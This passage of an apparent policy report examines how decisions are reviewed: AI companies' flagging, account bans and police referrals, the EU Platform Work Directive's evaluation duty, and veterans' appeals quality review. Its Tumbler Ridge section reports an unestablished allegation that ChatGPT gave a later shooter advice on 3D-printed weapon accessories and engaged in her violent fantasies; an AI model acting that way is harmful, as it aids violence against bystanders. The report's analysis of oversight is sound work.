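The breast cancer cases suggest how to combine the two. After the Board's first decision, Meta could have listed every removed post that mentioned breast cancer in its caption or image and had people review a random sample of 400. That would have estimated the error rate for those posts to within about 5 percentage points. A second sample after July 2021 would have shown whether the new text detection worked. The count of 2,500 posts sent to reviewers does not show this. The list would have missed posts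 whose text the software couldn't read, so people would still have had to do some searching by hand.

Meta could also let the Board, or another outside group, relabel a few hundred removals drawn at random from its precision sample. The FTC's assessor already has a comparable power over the privacy programme. Outside content reviewers would see posts that nobody had appealed, and could check whether Meta's 91 per cent precision figure depends on how generously its own reviewers interpret the rules.

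## OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated flags and account bans

Meta's content rules mostly apply to posts that people chose to share with others, but AI chatbot companies check conversations that users often regard as private. These companies can make serious mistakes by banning someone who did nothing wrong or by failing to act on someone who is planning violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but decided not to tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

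### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews automated flags. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan what users write and how they behave. When a tool flags something, trained staff read it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. A small number of escalated cases get a deeper investigation under structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

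OpenAI's 2024 transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) describes software that counts each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. Human agents typically judged the individual violations that led to a closure.

Anthropic uses versions of its chatbot, Claude, as classifiers, each built to detect a particular kind of violation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company may respond to a classifier's result by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply or, occasionally, by stopping the reply. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account. Its Safeguards team includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, much like the review group in the first section.

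A violent user therefore has to cross several thresholds before the police hear of her. Staff can correct a mistaken flag, but they never see a conversation that no tool flagged.

### The decision not to call the police

OpenAI described the Tumbler Ridge case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned it for violating the usage policy but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

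OpenAI had explained the threshold a few days earlier. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it tries not to refer too many people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

Press reports describe a disagreement that O'Leary does not mention. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

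On 10 February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, in a statement quoted in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

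### How the referral criteria changed

Several parts of a review cycle were in place in June 2025. Software flagged the case, employees read it and had a standard to apply, and their disagreement apparently reached someone with the authority to settle it. Neither OpenAI's letter nor the press reports show whether the employees recorded their verdicts separately, whether the leaders wrote down their reasons, or whether anyone later used the case to reconsider the standard.

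It would have been a good case for that purpose, because the disagreement raised the policy question of how much of a plan a user has to reveal before OpenAI calls the police.

OpenAI did change its answer to that question. O'Leary writes that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today". The company's public wording changed too. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it said that it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm.

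It is hard to tell from the timing whether review or the shooting led to the change. O'Leary, writing 16 days after the shooting, dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so that work probably began before the shooting. But she does not say in her letter when the new criteria took effect or what prompted them, and she does not connect them to the staff disagreement.

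Other changes clearly came after the harm. Two days after meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic assessment of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violent activity. These assessments are similar to the threshold tuning that banks do. OpenAI did not say how often it would assess the thresholds, who would do it, or whether it would publish the results.

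If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI staff could have used them to review accounts already banned for violence under the old criteria. According to OpenAI, it would have referred this account to the police under the new criteria. O'Leary does not mention such a review, and a referral might not have prevented the attack.

Everyone who reads the file now knows what happened next, which makes a referral look more obvious than it may have in June. A fairer test of the new criteria would be to mix this file, with the names removed, into a set of other violent conversations and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise it. If the reviewers refer this user but also half of the others, the criteria catch her only because they flag so many users.

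### How many referrals are too many

OpenAI's worry about excessive referrals has a statistical basis, because few people who write about violence commit any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of the users later attack someone. Even very good criteria, which referred 1,000 of the users and included four of the five attackers, would also report 996 people who were not going to attack anyone.

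That could still be the right choice. Police can compare a referral with information that a chatbot company doesn't have, and they don't have to start by visiting someone's home. CityNews reports that Van Rootselaar had posted elsewhere online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. OpenAI's reviewers were working from her use of ChatGPT and may not have known this. How many mistaken referrals are acceptable depends partly on what the police do with them, so a review group would need someone who knows how police handle referrals.

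*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for more openness about the companies' practices instead of more reporting to the police. O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's referrals, but OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't list the number of users it referred to the police over possible violence. For the first half of 2026, the page does list 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 child-safety reports. Without the number of police referrals, outsiders can't tell how many more referrals the flexible criteria led to.

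Canadian politicians have pressed for rules set outside the company. After a meeting in March, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI would work with the province on recommendations for federal standards on reporting problematic conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *Calls to ban AI & social media for youth are growing* (2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

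### Allegations about the chatbot's replies

OpenAI has acknowledged the flag, the ban, the decision not to refer and the second account. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that the chatbot gave the user advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. This allegation has not been established as fact. If it is true, somebody would have to find out why the model replied as it did, as well as review the decision about her account.

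The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that in February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner requested information about OpenAI's policies and the shooter's exchanges with its applications. The commissioner's office says that OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. Several victims and their families have also sued the company, and the provincial government says it is pursuing legal options.

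### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its latest figures (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026, updated in July). The table compares these with figures from Anthropic (2025) and from the January 2026 edition of the same report. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

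| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is an error rate. The 10.6 per cent covers only people who appealed, who are unrepresentative, as the section on sampling explained. Using the 0.37 per cent as an error rate assumes that every ban nobody appealed was correct. About 11 million bans in the latest period were not appealed. If 1 per cent of those were wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned another 110,000 accounts, and if 5 per cent were wrong, another 550,000. A random sample of 400 of these bans could distinguish the two cases. Four errors would give a range of 0.4 to 2.5 per cent, and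 20 errors a range of 3.3 to 7.6 per cent.

The counts also may not cover the same cases. Some people who appealed in January had presumably lost their accounts in December, and some appeals from June may still have been undecided when the period ended. Appeal outcomes can be wrong too, since Anthropic's own Safeguards team investigates the appeals.

The reasons for bans also vary. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. A traveller whose location the software misread might win an appeal more easily than someone banned over an ambiguous conversation. Anthropic's totals combine these reasons, so a change in the mix could change both percentages even if each type of decision were as accurate as before.

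That makes the jump in 2026 hard to interpret. Bans rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The cause could be a faulty detection tool, a more generous appeals team, or a campaign against one kind of account that often turned out to be legitimate. Spammers creating accounts in bulk would explain the number of bans, but they might be expected to abandon those accounts instead of appealing, and appeals stayed at about 3.5 per cent of bans. Anthropic could narrow down the explanation by publishing the reasons for the bans and reversals.

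OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no overall count of bans or appeals to compare with these figures, but it links to reports on the company's moderation in the EU.

### What the companies disclose about sampling

OpenAI's 2024 DSA report comes closest to describing a sampled review. Human raters "periodically review" the outputs of its automated systems for accuracy, which helps the company find and fix weak areas in its classifiers. Internal experts also regularly check the work of the agents who judge violations. OpenAI does not explain in the report how it chooses cases for the raters, how often they review them, which departments take part or how many errors the raters find.

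In the report's one measure of improvement, a new version of OpenAI's moderation model scored 42 per cent better on an internal test that combines how many violations the model finds with how often its flags are right. The score is useful for choosing between versions, but it doesn't show what share of flags or bans in normal use were wrong.

Later documents are less specific. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight of automated systems, and its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) refers to teams that continuously monitor and refine its tools. Anthropic uses human review as an extra check when Claude grades another Claude model's answers before release, but this tests the model, not account bans. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers and action against accounts in its overview,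 without mentioning a sample.

In these documents, neither company discloses a random sample of its enforcement decisions with a review schedule and a list of the functions involved, though either may well have one. The companies also file detailed data tables with their EU reports. A firm may keep its checks private to limit what people who misuse its products learn about them but, as at IRCC, that doesn't justify withholding the sample size and error rate.

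Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI a point for its handling of security incidents but none for disclosing how it reports incidents in which people misuse its model to cause harm.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The stricter duties apply from January 2027. According to Pinsent Masons, they include annual independent audits, and regulators can demand data. An auditor could ask for a random sample of account bans, although it is unclear how far a search-engine designation covers decisions about private conversations.

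### The privacy cost of reading conversations

Judging whether a flag or a ban was right usually requires someone to read what the user wrote. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their worst thoughts. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reported that many people were angry to learn that OpenAI's staff might read such conversations and pass some to the police. According to Dazed, Altman has pointed out that conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor have legal protection that ChatGPT conversations lack.

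The objection is stronger for a random sample of all conversations than for flagged ones. A flag gives staff at least some reason to read a conversation, but a random sample would expose people who did nothing to attract attention. Users who fear this may stop asking for help with the problems they most need to discuss.

To protect users' privacy, OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality and data protection rules. In 2025 it also said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. These measures reduce the chance that a reviewer misuses or leaks a conversation, but they don't prevent a stranger from reading it.

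Anthropic tries to reduce how much its staff have to read. One of its tools groups conversations into broad topics, so that staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual exchanges. Another summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. The first tool can show that a type of harm is becoming more common, but not whether Anthropic was right to ban a particular person. Summaries are more useful for that, although a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss whatever the model left out. A company could check for such omissions by having people read the full conversations behind a small random sample of summaries.

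How much a review intrudes on privacy also depends on which decisions the company samples. Reviewing 400 bans would mean reading the conversations of 400 people the company has already acted against, and a wrongly banned user might welcome the review. Randomly sampling unflagged conversations to find threats the classifiers missed would be far more intrusive. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contained a serious threat, staff would have to read about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

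To find missed threats, it makes more sense to sample conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, as U.S. Bank did with transactions, although reviewers would still read many innocent conversations.

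## The European Union's duty to evaluate decisions about platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to make delivery, ride-hailing and similar companies evaluate their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. States had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, largely choose how to check their account bans. Losing an account also matters more to a courier, who loses her income, than to a chatbot user, who can switch to another chatbot.

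### How an app manages work

A courier who opens a delivery app gives it her location and availability. When an order comes in, software picks a courier, calculates a price and offers her the job. It also records whether she accepts or refuses, how long the delivery takes and how the customer rates her. The company can use these records to decide which jobs or shifts to offer her next, and whether to suspend her account.

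According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and this kind of work has spread from deliveries and taxis to cleaning, care work and translation. Drivers told Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, during research across a dozen countries that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. An evaluation limited to suspensions would miss those drivers, because they kept their accounts by taking the rides.

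The directive therefore covers much more than suspensions. It applies to software that monitors work and to software that takes or supports decisions that significantly affect people, including decisions about recruitment, assignments, pay and working time. Because it includes decisions that software only supports, a company can't avoid the evaluation by having an employee approve each recommendation.

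### Deliveroo's shifts and Uber's suspensions

In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that riders who missed work got less access to later shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer who checked only whether those riders had missed their shifts would have agreed with the software every time. To find the fault, she would have had to ask why they were absent and whether the rule should treat a strike like any other absence.

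A union representative could make that review more accurate. Suppose the software reduces 1,000 riders' access to shifts over three months, 30 of them because they joined a one-day strike. A random sample of 100 would include about three of the strikers, and the log might not distinguish them from riders who overslept. The representative knows the date of the strike, so the reviewers can group the absences from that day separately and examine all of them.

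The dispute over Uber is partly about whether people reviewed the software's decisions at all. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. CNIL had received a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

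Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. This violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

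Uber disputes the findings and plans to appeal. In Mint's *Uber fined ₹9,226 crore over driver account suspensions without human review*, the company says fraud suspensions were generally short and that it never used an automated system to deactivate anyone permanently. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority says Uber has since ended the infringements, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Uber soll in den Niederlanden 825 Millionen Euro Strafe zahlen*.

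A written policy of human review would not settle this disagreement, because an employee can approve a recommendation in seconds without opening the file. A log of what she opened, how long she spent on it and how often she overrode the software would be better evidence. If Uber had been required to evaluate its decisions every two years from the start of 2018, it would have had to do so twice before the end of 2022.

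### What Article 10 requires

The first paragraph of Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate "the impact of individual decisions" on the people who work through them, including on working conditions and equal treatment. Platforms must do this "regularly and in any event every two years", so two years is the longest permitted interval. A platform that changes its pay formula every month may need to evaluate more often.

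Evaluating impact can reveal faults that an error rate would miss, such as a rule that punishes strikers even when the software applies it correctly. But a platform might present average earnings as an evaluation of impact without reviewing a single case. An average for earnings per delivery would also leave out the time workers spend waiting for orders without pay. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that workers described spending 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours this way.

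The second paragraph of Article 10 requires a platform to have enough staff for the evaluation, with the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. A platform that understaffed its evaluation the way U.S. Bank understaffed its alert investigations would breach the article.

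If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or finds that individual decisions have infringed someone's rights, the third paragraph requires it to take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future. These include modifying the system or stopping its use "if appropriate", so such a finding doesn't automatically require the platform to abandon the system.

Some harmful mistakes fall outside this duty. If the software keeps underpricing deliveries because its map shows a closed bridge as open, couriers lose time and money. But the third paragraph does not require the platform to fix the map unless the low pay infringes a right, such as the minimum wage for couriers who are employees.

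The fourth paragraph requires the platform to send information on the evaluation to workers' representatives, and to give it to workers and national authorities who ask. The platform does not have to publish anything.

Under the fifth paragraph, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, and any other equally detrimental decision. Software may still offer jobs and set prices. The evaluation needs to include these human decisions as well, because automation bias can affect whoever decides on a suspension.

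### The worker's own right to a review

Article 11 separately lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision about her that software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and she can then request a review.

| | Evaluation (Article 10) | Individual review (Article 11) |
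|---|---|---|
| When | At least every two years | When the worker or her representative asks |
| What it covers | The effects of decisions on everyone who works through the platform | One decision about one person |
| Who receives the result | Workers' representatives, and others on request | The person who asked, in writing, within two weeks |
| If the platform infringed someone's rights | It must prevent similar decisions | It must also correct the decision or pay compensation |

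Under Article 11, the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it. But if a courier requests a review ten days after her suspension, the reply may not be due until day 24, ten days after the correction deadline.

An evaluation could uncover a courier's wrongful suspension almost two years after it happened. Because Article 11 does not make correction depend on a request, the platform would apparently still have to reinstate her, or compensate her if that was no longer possible. A platform that treated the evaluation only as a statistical exercise could overlook this duty.

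Individual reviews have the same limits as other appeals. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. This suggests mistakes were common among these workers, but the figures don't give an error rate for deactivations. The survey counted workers, not deactivations, and some workers were deactivated more than once. Some who were never cleared may also have done nothing wrong.

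### How little an evaluation could involve

Article 10 sets no sample size, no method of choosing cases and no standard for calling a decision wrong. Without a required sample size, platforms have an incentive to review few decisions, because the third paragraph requires them to change their systems only if they find a problem. If 1 per cent of suspensions infringe someone's rights, a random sample of 20 files has only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so a platform could review 20 files and truthfully report that it had found no infringements.

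Workers' representatives could object to such a small sample, and a national authority could ask to see the evaluation and decide that the platform had not used "sufficient human resources". But the directive gives no figure that either could cite.

Discrimination is even harder to find. To test whether couriers from one ethnic group receive worse offers, someone has to know which couriers belong to that group. Article 7 prohibits platforms from using their monitoring and decision systems to infer ethnic origin, religion, health or union membership. The ban protects workers, but it may leave the company without the data to compare how it treats different groups.

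Workers could supply that data voluntarily. Article 9 gives them the right to have their personal data from these systems, including ratings, sent directly to a third party. A union could collect the records of members willing to state their ethnic origin and compare their offers and pay. Reviewers could find a pattern to investigate in these records but, as with a targeted sample, could not tell how common it is.

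### Who represents the couriers

The evaluation must cover decisions about self-employed people, but the directive gives only "workers' representatives" the right to take part in it. This term means unions or elected representatives of people who are employees or whom the law treats as employees. Article 15 lists the rights available to representatives of self-employed people, and taking part in the evaluation is not among them. These representatives can receive information about the evaluation, but only for the purpose of protecting personal data.

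This could exclude many people, because platforms typically treat those who work through them as freelancers. The European Commission estimates that about one in five are really employees. Under the directive, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A union may have to establish that the people it represents are employees before it can join the evaluation.

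Even a union with a right to take part depends on the company for data. Platforms must tell workers' representatives which main parameters the software uses and how much weight each has. Representatives can also ask for average hours and income. The directive does not expressly give them a log of individual decisions so they can draw their own sample. If the company chooses the cases, the union can question the results but cannot check whether the selection was fair. Giving the union a list of decisions without names and letting it pick the files at random would solve much of this problem.

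Checking the sample also takes expertise. Under Article 13, workers' representatives can bring in an expert when a platform introduces or substantially changes a system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's expenses, as long as they are proportionate. The article doesn't mention the evaluation done every two years, so a platform could refuse to pay for a statistician to check it.

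### Cost, fraud and trade secrets

Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. The cost of reviewing decisions depends on which ones a platform reviews. Uber said it had deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021, and argued that its fine was excessive partly because few drivers were affected. Spending four hours on each of those drivers would take about 500 hours a year, roughly a third of one employee's time, so cost is a weak argument against reviewing these deactivations carefully.

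Job offers and price calculations are far more numerous, so a platform cannot have people check them all. Sampling would keep the cost manageable.

Platforms have a better argument in cases of fraud. If a thief has taken over a courier's account, waiting for an employee to read the file gives the thief more time to use the account. Italy's new law lets a platform suspend an account for up to 72 hours to prevent fraud or unauthorised access, or to protect safety, according to Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026), a trade-press summary. Article 10 contains no such exception, so a court may have to decide whether the two are compatible. An innocent courier can lose three days' income this way, which is a good reason to include these short suspensions in the evaluation.

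A platform can also object that explaining its fraud rules would help people evade them. If drivers knew how long a detour had to be to count as suspicious, some would stay just below the limit. But the duty to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance probably doesn't extend to exact thresholds. Article 21 lets national courts order the disclosure of confidential evidence in legal proceedings if they can protect it. The directive is less clear about what representatives may see during an evaluation, though a confidentiality agreement could cover the rules themselves. As at IRCC, the need to keep the rules secret is a poor reason to withhold the sample size and error rate.

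### After the December deadline

Twenty-three of the 27 member states missed the deadline to implement the directive, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not yet published a draft.

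Poland published its draft in August. Interia's opinion article *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* reports that the draft attracted more than 700 comments and that the labour minister now expects the law to take effect in 2027. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet rely on Article 10 against the company that runs her app. The GDPR still restricts purely automated decisions about her, as it did for Uber's drivers, but it doesn't give her union a right to take part in a periodic evaluation.

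The Italian law took effect on 2 December. According to Lavori Pubblici's summary, platforms must analyse the impact of individual decisions at least every two years, using staff who are competent and independent enough to intervene. Apart from the 72-hour exception, a suspension or termination is void unless a human decided it. Voiding the decision could help a courier more directly than a fine, which goes to the state. The summary mentions no sample size, error standard or duty to publish the analysis.

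Unions and employers could agree on those details, because Article 28 allows collective agreements to set more specific rules on how platforms handle personal data in evaluations. A national law can also go further than the directive. However, the labour-law scholar Benincasa criticised Italy's draft in *Lavoro mediante piattaforma digitale* (2026) for giving collective bargaining too small a role. The union federation Cisl complained in *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali* (2026) that the government had approved the draft without first consulting unions and employers.

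Enforcement may also be complicated. Data protection authorities supervise Article 10 where personal data is concerned, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Key4biz's *Più tutele per rider e lavoratori gestiti da piattaforme digitali* reports that Italy's data protection authority warned of an overlap between its powers and the labour inspectorate's, including on human oversight. Under the draft, a platform could have faced two sets of penalties for the same conduct.

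By 2 December 2029, the Commission must review how the directive is working. A platform that takes the full two years may not finish its first evaluation until December 2028, even in the four countries that acted on time. The Commission may therefore have only one round of evaluations to consider. Platforms don't have to publish them, so the Commission will depend heavily on what national authorities and workers' representatives have obtained.

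## Two field tests of whether review changes decisions

The European Union's evaluation duty depends on the idea that people who examine past decisions will make better ones afterwards. Few researchers have tested that idea against a proper comparison group. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho led two field tests that did, both on decisions made by people, not software. In one, quality review of veterans' appeals had no measurable effect on what later happened to the decisions. In the other, restaurant inspectors around Seattle changed how they worked. In an account published by Stanford Law School, Ho attributes the lack of evidence on peer review in government to the perceived cost and logistics of experiments, and to ethical and political concerns about them.

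### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An American veteran who disagrees with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about a disability claim can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. If she loses there, she can go to a federal court, which may reverse the decision or remand it, sending the case back to the Board. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), about 90 judges at the Board decided some 50,000 cases a year, and a disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve. A faulty decision could add a good deal to that wait.

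The Board set up a quality review programme in 1998 to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions returned to it. A team of full-time staff attorneys read a random sample of between 5 and 10 per cent of the judges' drafts. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the programme worked. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and suspected that its work wasn't helping veterans.

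Random selection makes the study persuasive. If supervisors had sent the attorneys the drafts they were worried about, the reviewed decisions would have been harder cases, and courts might have sent more of them back even if the attorneys had improved every one. With random selection, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts had, on average, the same mix of judges, claims and lawyers. Review was the only systematic difference between the two groups, so a difference in later appeals or remands would be its effect.

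The reviewed group has to include the drafts the attorneys passed as well as those they criticised. Criticised drafts were presumably worse to begin with, so comparing only those with unreviewed drafts would bring back the original problem.

The programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and the sample was large enough to make this a strong result. If the programme reviewed 5 per cent of 600,000 decisions, the margin of error on the difference in appeal rates between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would be at most about 0.6 percentage points. The programme may have had a very small effect, but the Board wanted a larger one and had assigned some of its best attorneys to the work for nearly 15 years.

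The comparison can't detect an improvement that reached both groups. If judges took more care over every draft because the attorneys might pick it for review, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally. This is hard to rule out, but the court kept sending decisions back at a high rate, so a large general improvement seems unlikely.

### A lenient standard and a published accuracy rate

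Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because measuring accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. The review team produced that figure, one of the performance measures that affected the Board's funding. Each error an attorney recorded might help a veteran, but it also lowered the Board's reported accuracy.

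The attorneys applied a very deferential standard. SIEPR reports that when a veteran appealed a decision the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. The attorneys' approval was therefore almost no protection against a remand. Appealed decisions are unrepresentative, however, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the passed decisions were faulty.

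An example with partly invented numbers shows how such a standard limits what review can achieve. Suppose the attorneys read 1,000 drafts and find errors in 60, for an accuracy rate of 94 per cent. Veterans later appeal 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including six of the 60 that the attorneys criticised. Even if the judges corrected all 60 perfectly, the review could affect only those six appeals. Of the other 94, the court would send back about 70, which is more than the 60 drafts in which the attorneys found errors.

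The accuracy rate also stayed high when the Board sped up. Its output rose 62 per cent, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and it reported 94 per cent accuracy for 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by Ho and his co-author David Marcus. In 2017, about 100 of the Board's staff attorneys had told congressional committees that higher production quotas and poor training were preventing accurate decisions, which counts against better staffing as an explanation. The general counsel of the Board's parent department had questioned the accuracy rate as early as 2010 because so many decisions were being sent back.

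### The Board's process in 2023

The Board was still using a similar process years after the study ended. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, described it to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Reviewing attorneys use checklists and look only for errors that are "undebatable", because the Board wants to respect the judges' discretion. They meet twice a week to discuss possible errors, and a majority of the attorneys and their chief must agree before anyone sends the judge a memorandum. The judge can ignore the memorandum, and the Board doesn't track whether judges make the corrections.

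A judge who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, but the office receives only about one such request a month. Judges may accept nearly all the criticism, or they may find it easier to ignore a memorandum than to contest it. The Board could find out which by comparing each memorandum with the decision it eventually issued.

In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts in the newer type of appeal, so the Board reported 91.9 per cent accuracy. Over the four years to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80 per cent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

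In the Board's partial defence, about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remands concerned an inadequate explanation, which isn't the same as a wrong outcome. Board officials argued that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad licence to send cases back. They also pointed out that the parties often agree to a remand in mediation, before any judge has examined the case. However, court officials told GAO that these agreements generally involve acknowledging that VA made a legal or factual error or needs more information. A veteran whose case is sent back also has to wait for another decision, even if the first was only badly explained.

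Curda also reported that the Board had not analysed the underlying causes of the remands. Its officials said reducing remands was not their goal, although it had been one of the programme's express goals during the period that Ho and colleagues studied. GAO couldn't verify the accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined because the Board had lost the original data. One official calculated the rates, and nobody checked the work.

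### Errors that reviewers missed at the Veterans Benefits Administration

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), another part of the department, makes the initial decisions on veterans' claims. Its Quality Review Team programme checks the work of individual employees. The programme's reviewers used a stricter standard, counting every error as critical whether or not it changed the outcome, but they still missed a great deal.

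The VA inspector general's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) examined 180 reviews that the teams completed between July and September 2018. In 63 of them, the reviewer had missed at least one error. The inspector general estimated that reviewers missed at least one error in 9,900 of the 28,400 reviews in those three months, or 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 27 to 44 per cent. In one case, a reviewer and a colleague who checked the review both missed a mistake that had underpaid a veteran with lymphoma by more than $70,000.

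A second reviewer didn't seem to help. The inspector general found missed errors in 42 of 120 reviews that a colleague had checked and in 21 of 60 that no one had, or 35 per cent of each. The two groups weren't randomly chosen, since a colleague checked only reviews in which the first reviewer had cited an error, and those claims may have been more complicated. But the colleague was supposed to do only a "quick-touch review", mainly to confirm the errors already cited. If the first reviewer wrongly found no errors, no one checked the review.

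The reviewers also graded one another's work, and their average score was 99 per cent. The programme's chief suggested they might be protecting their colleagues.

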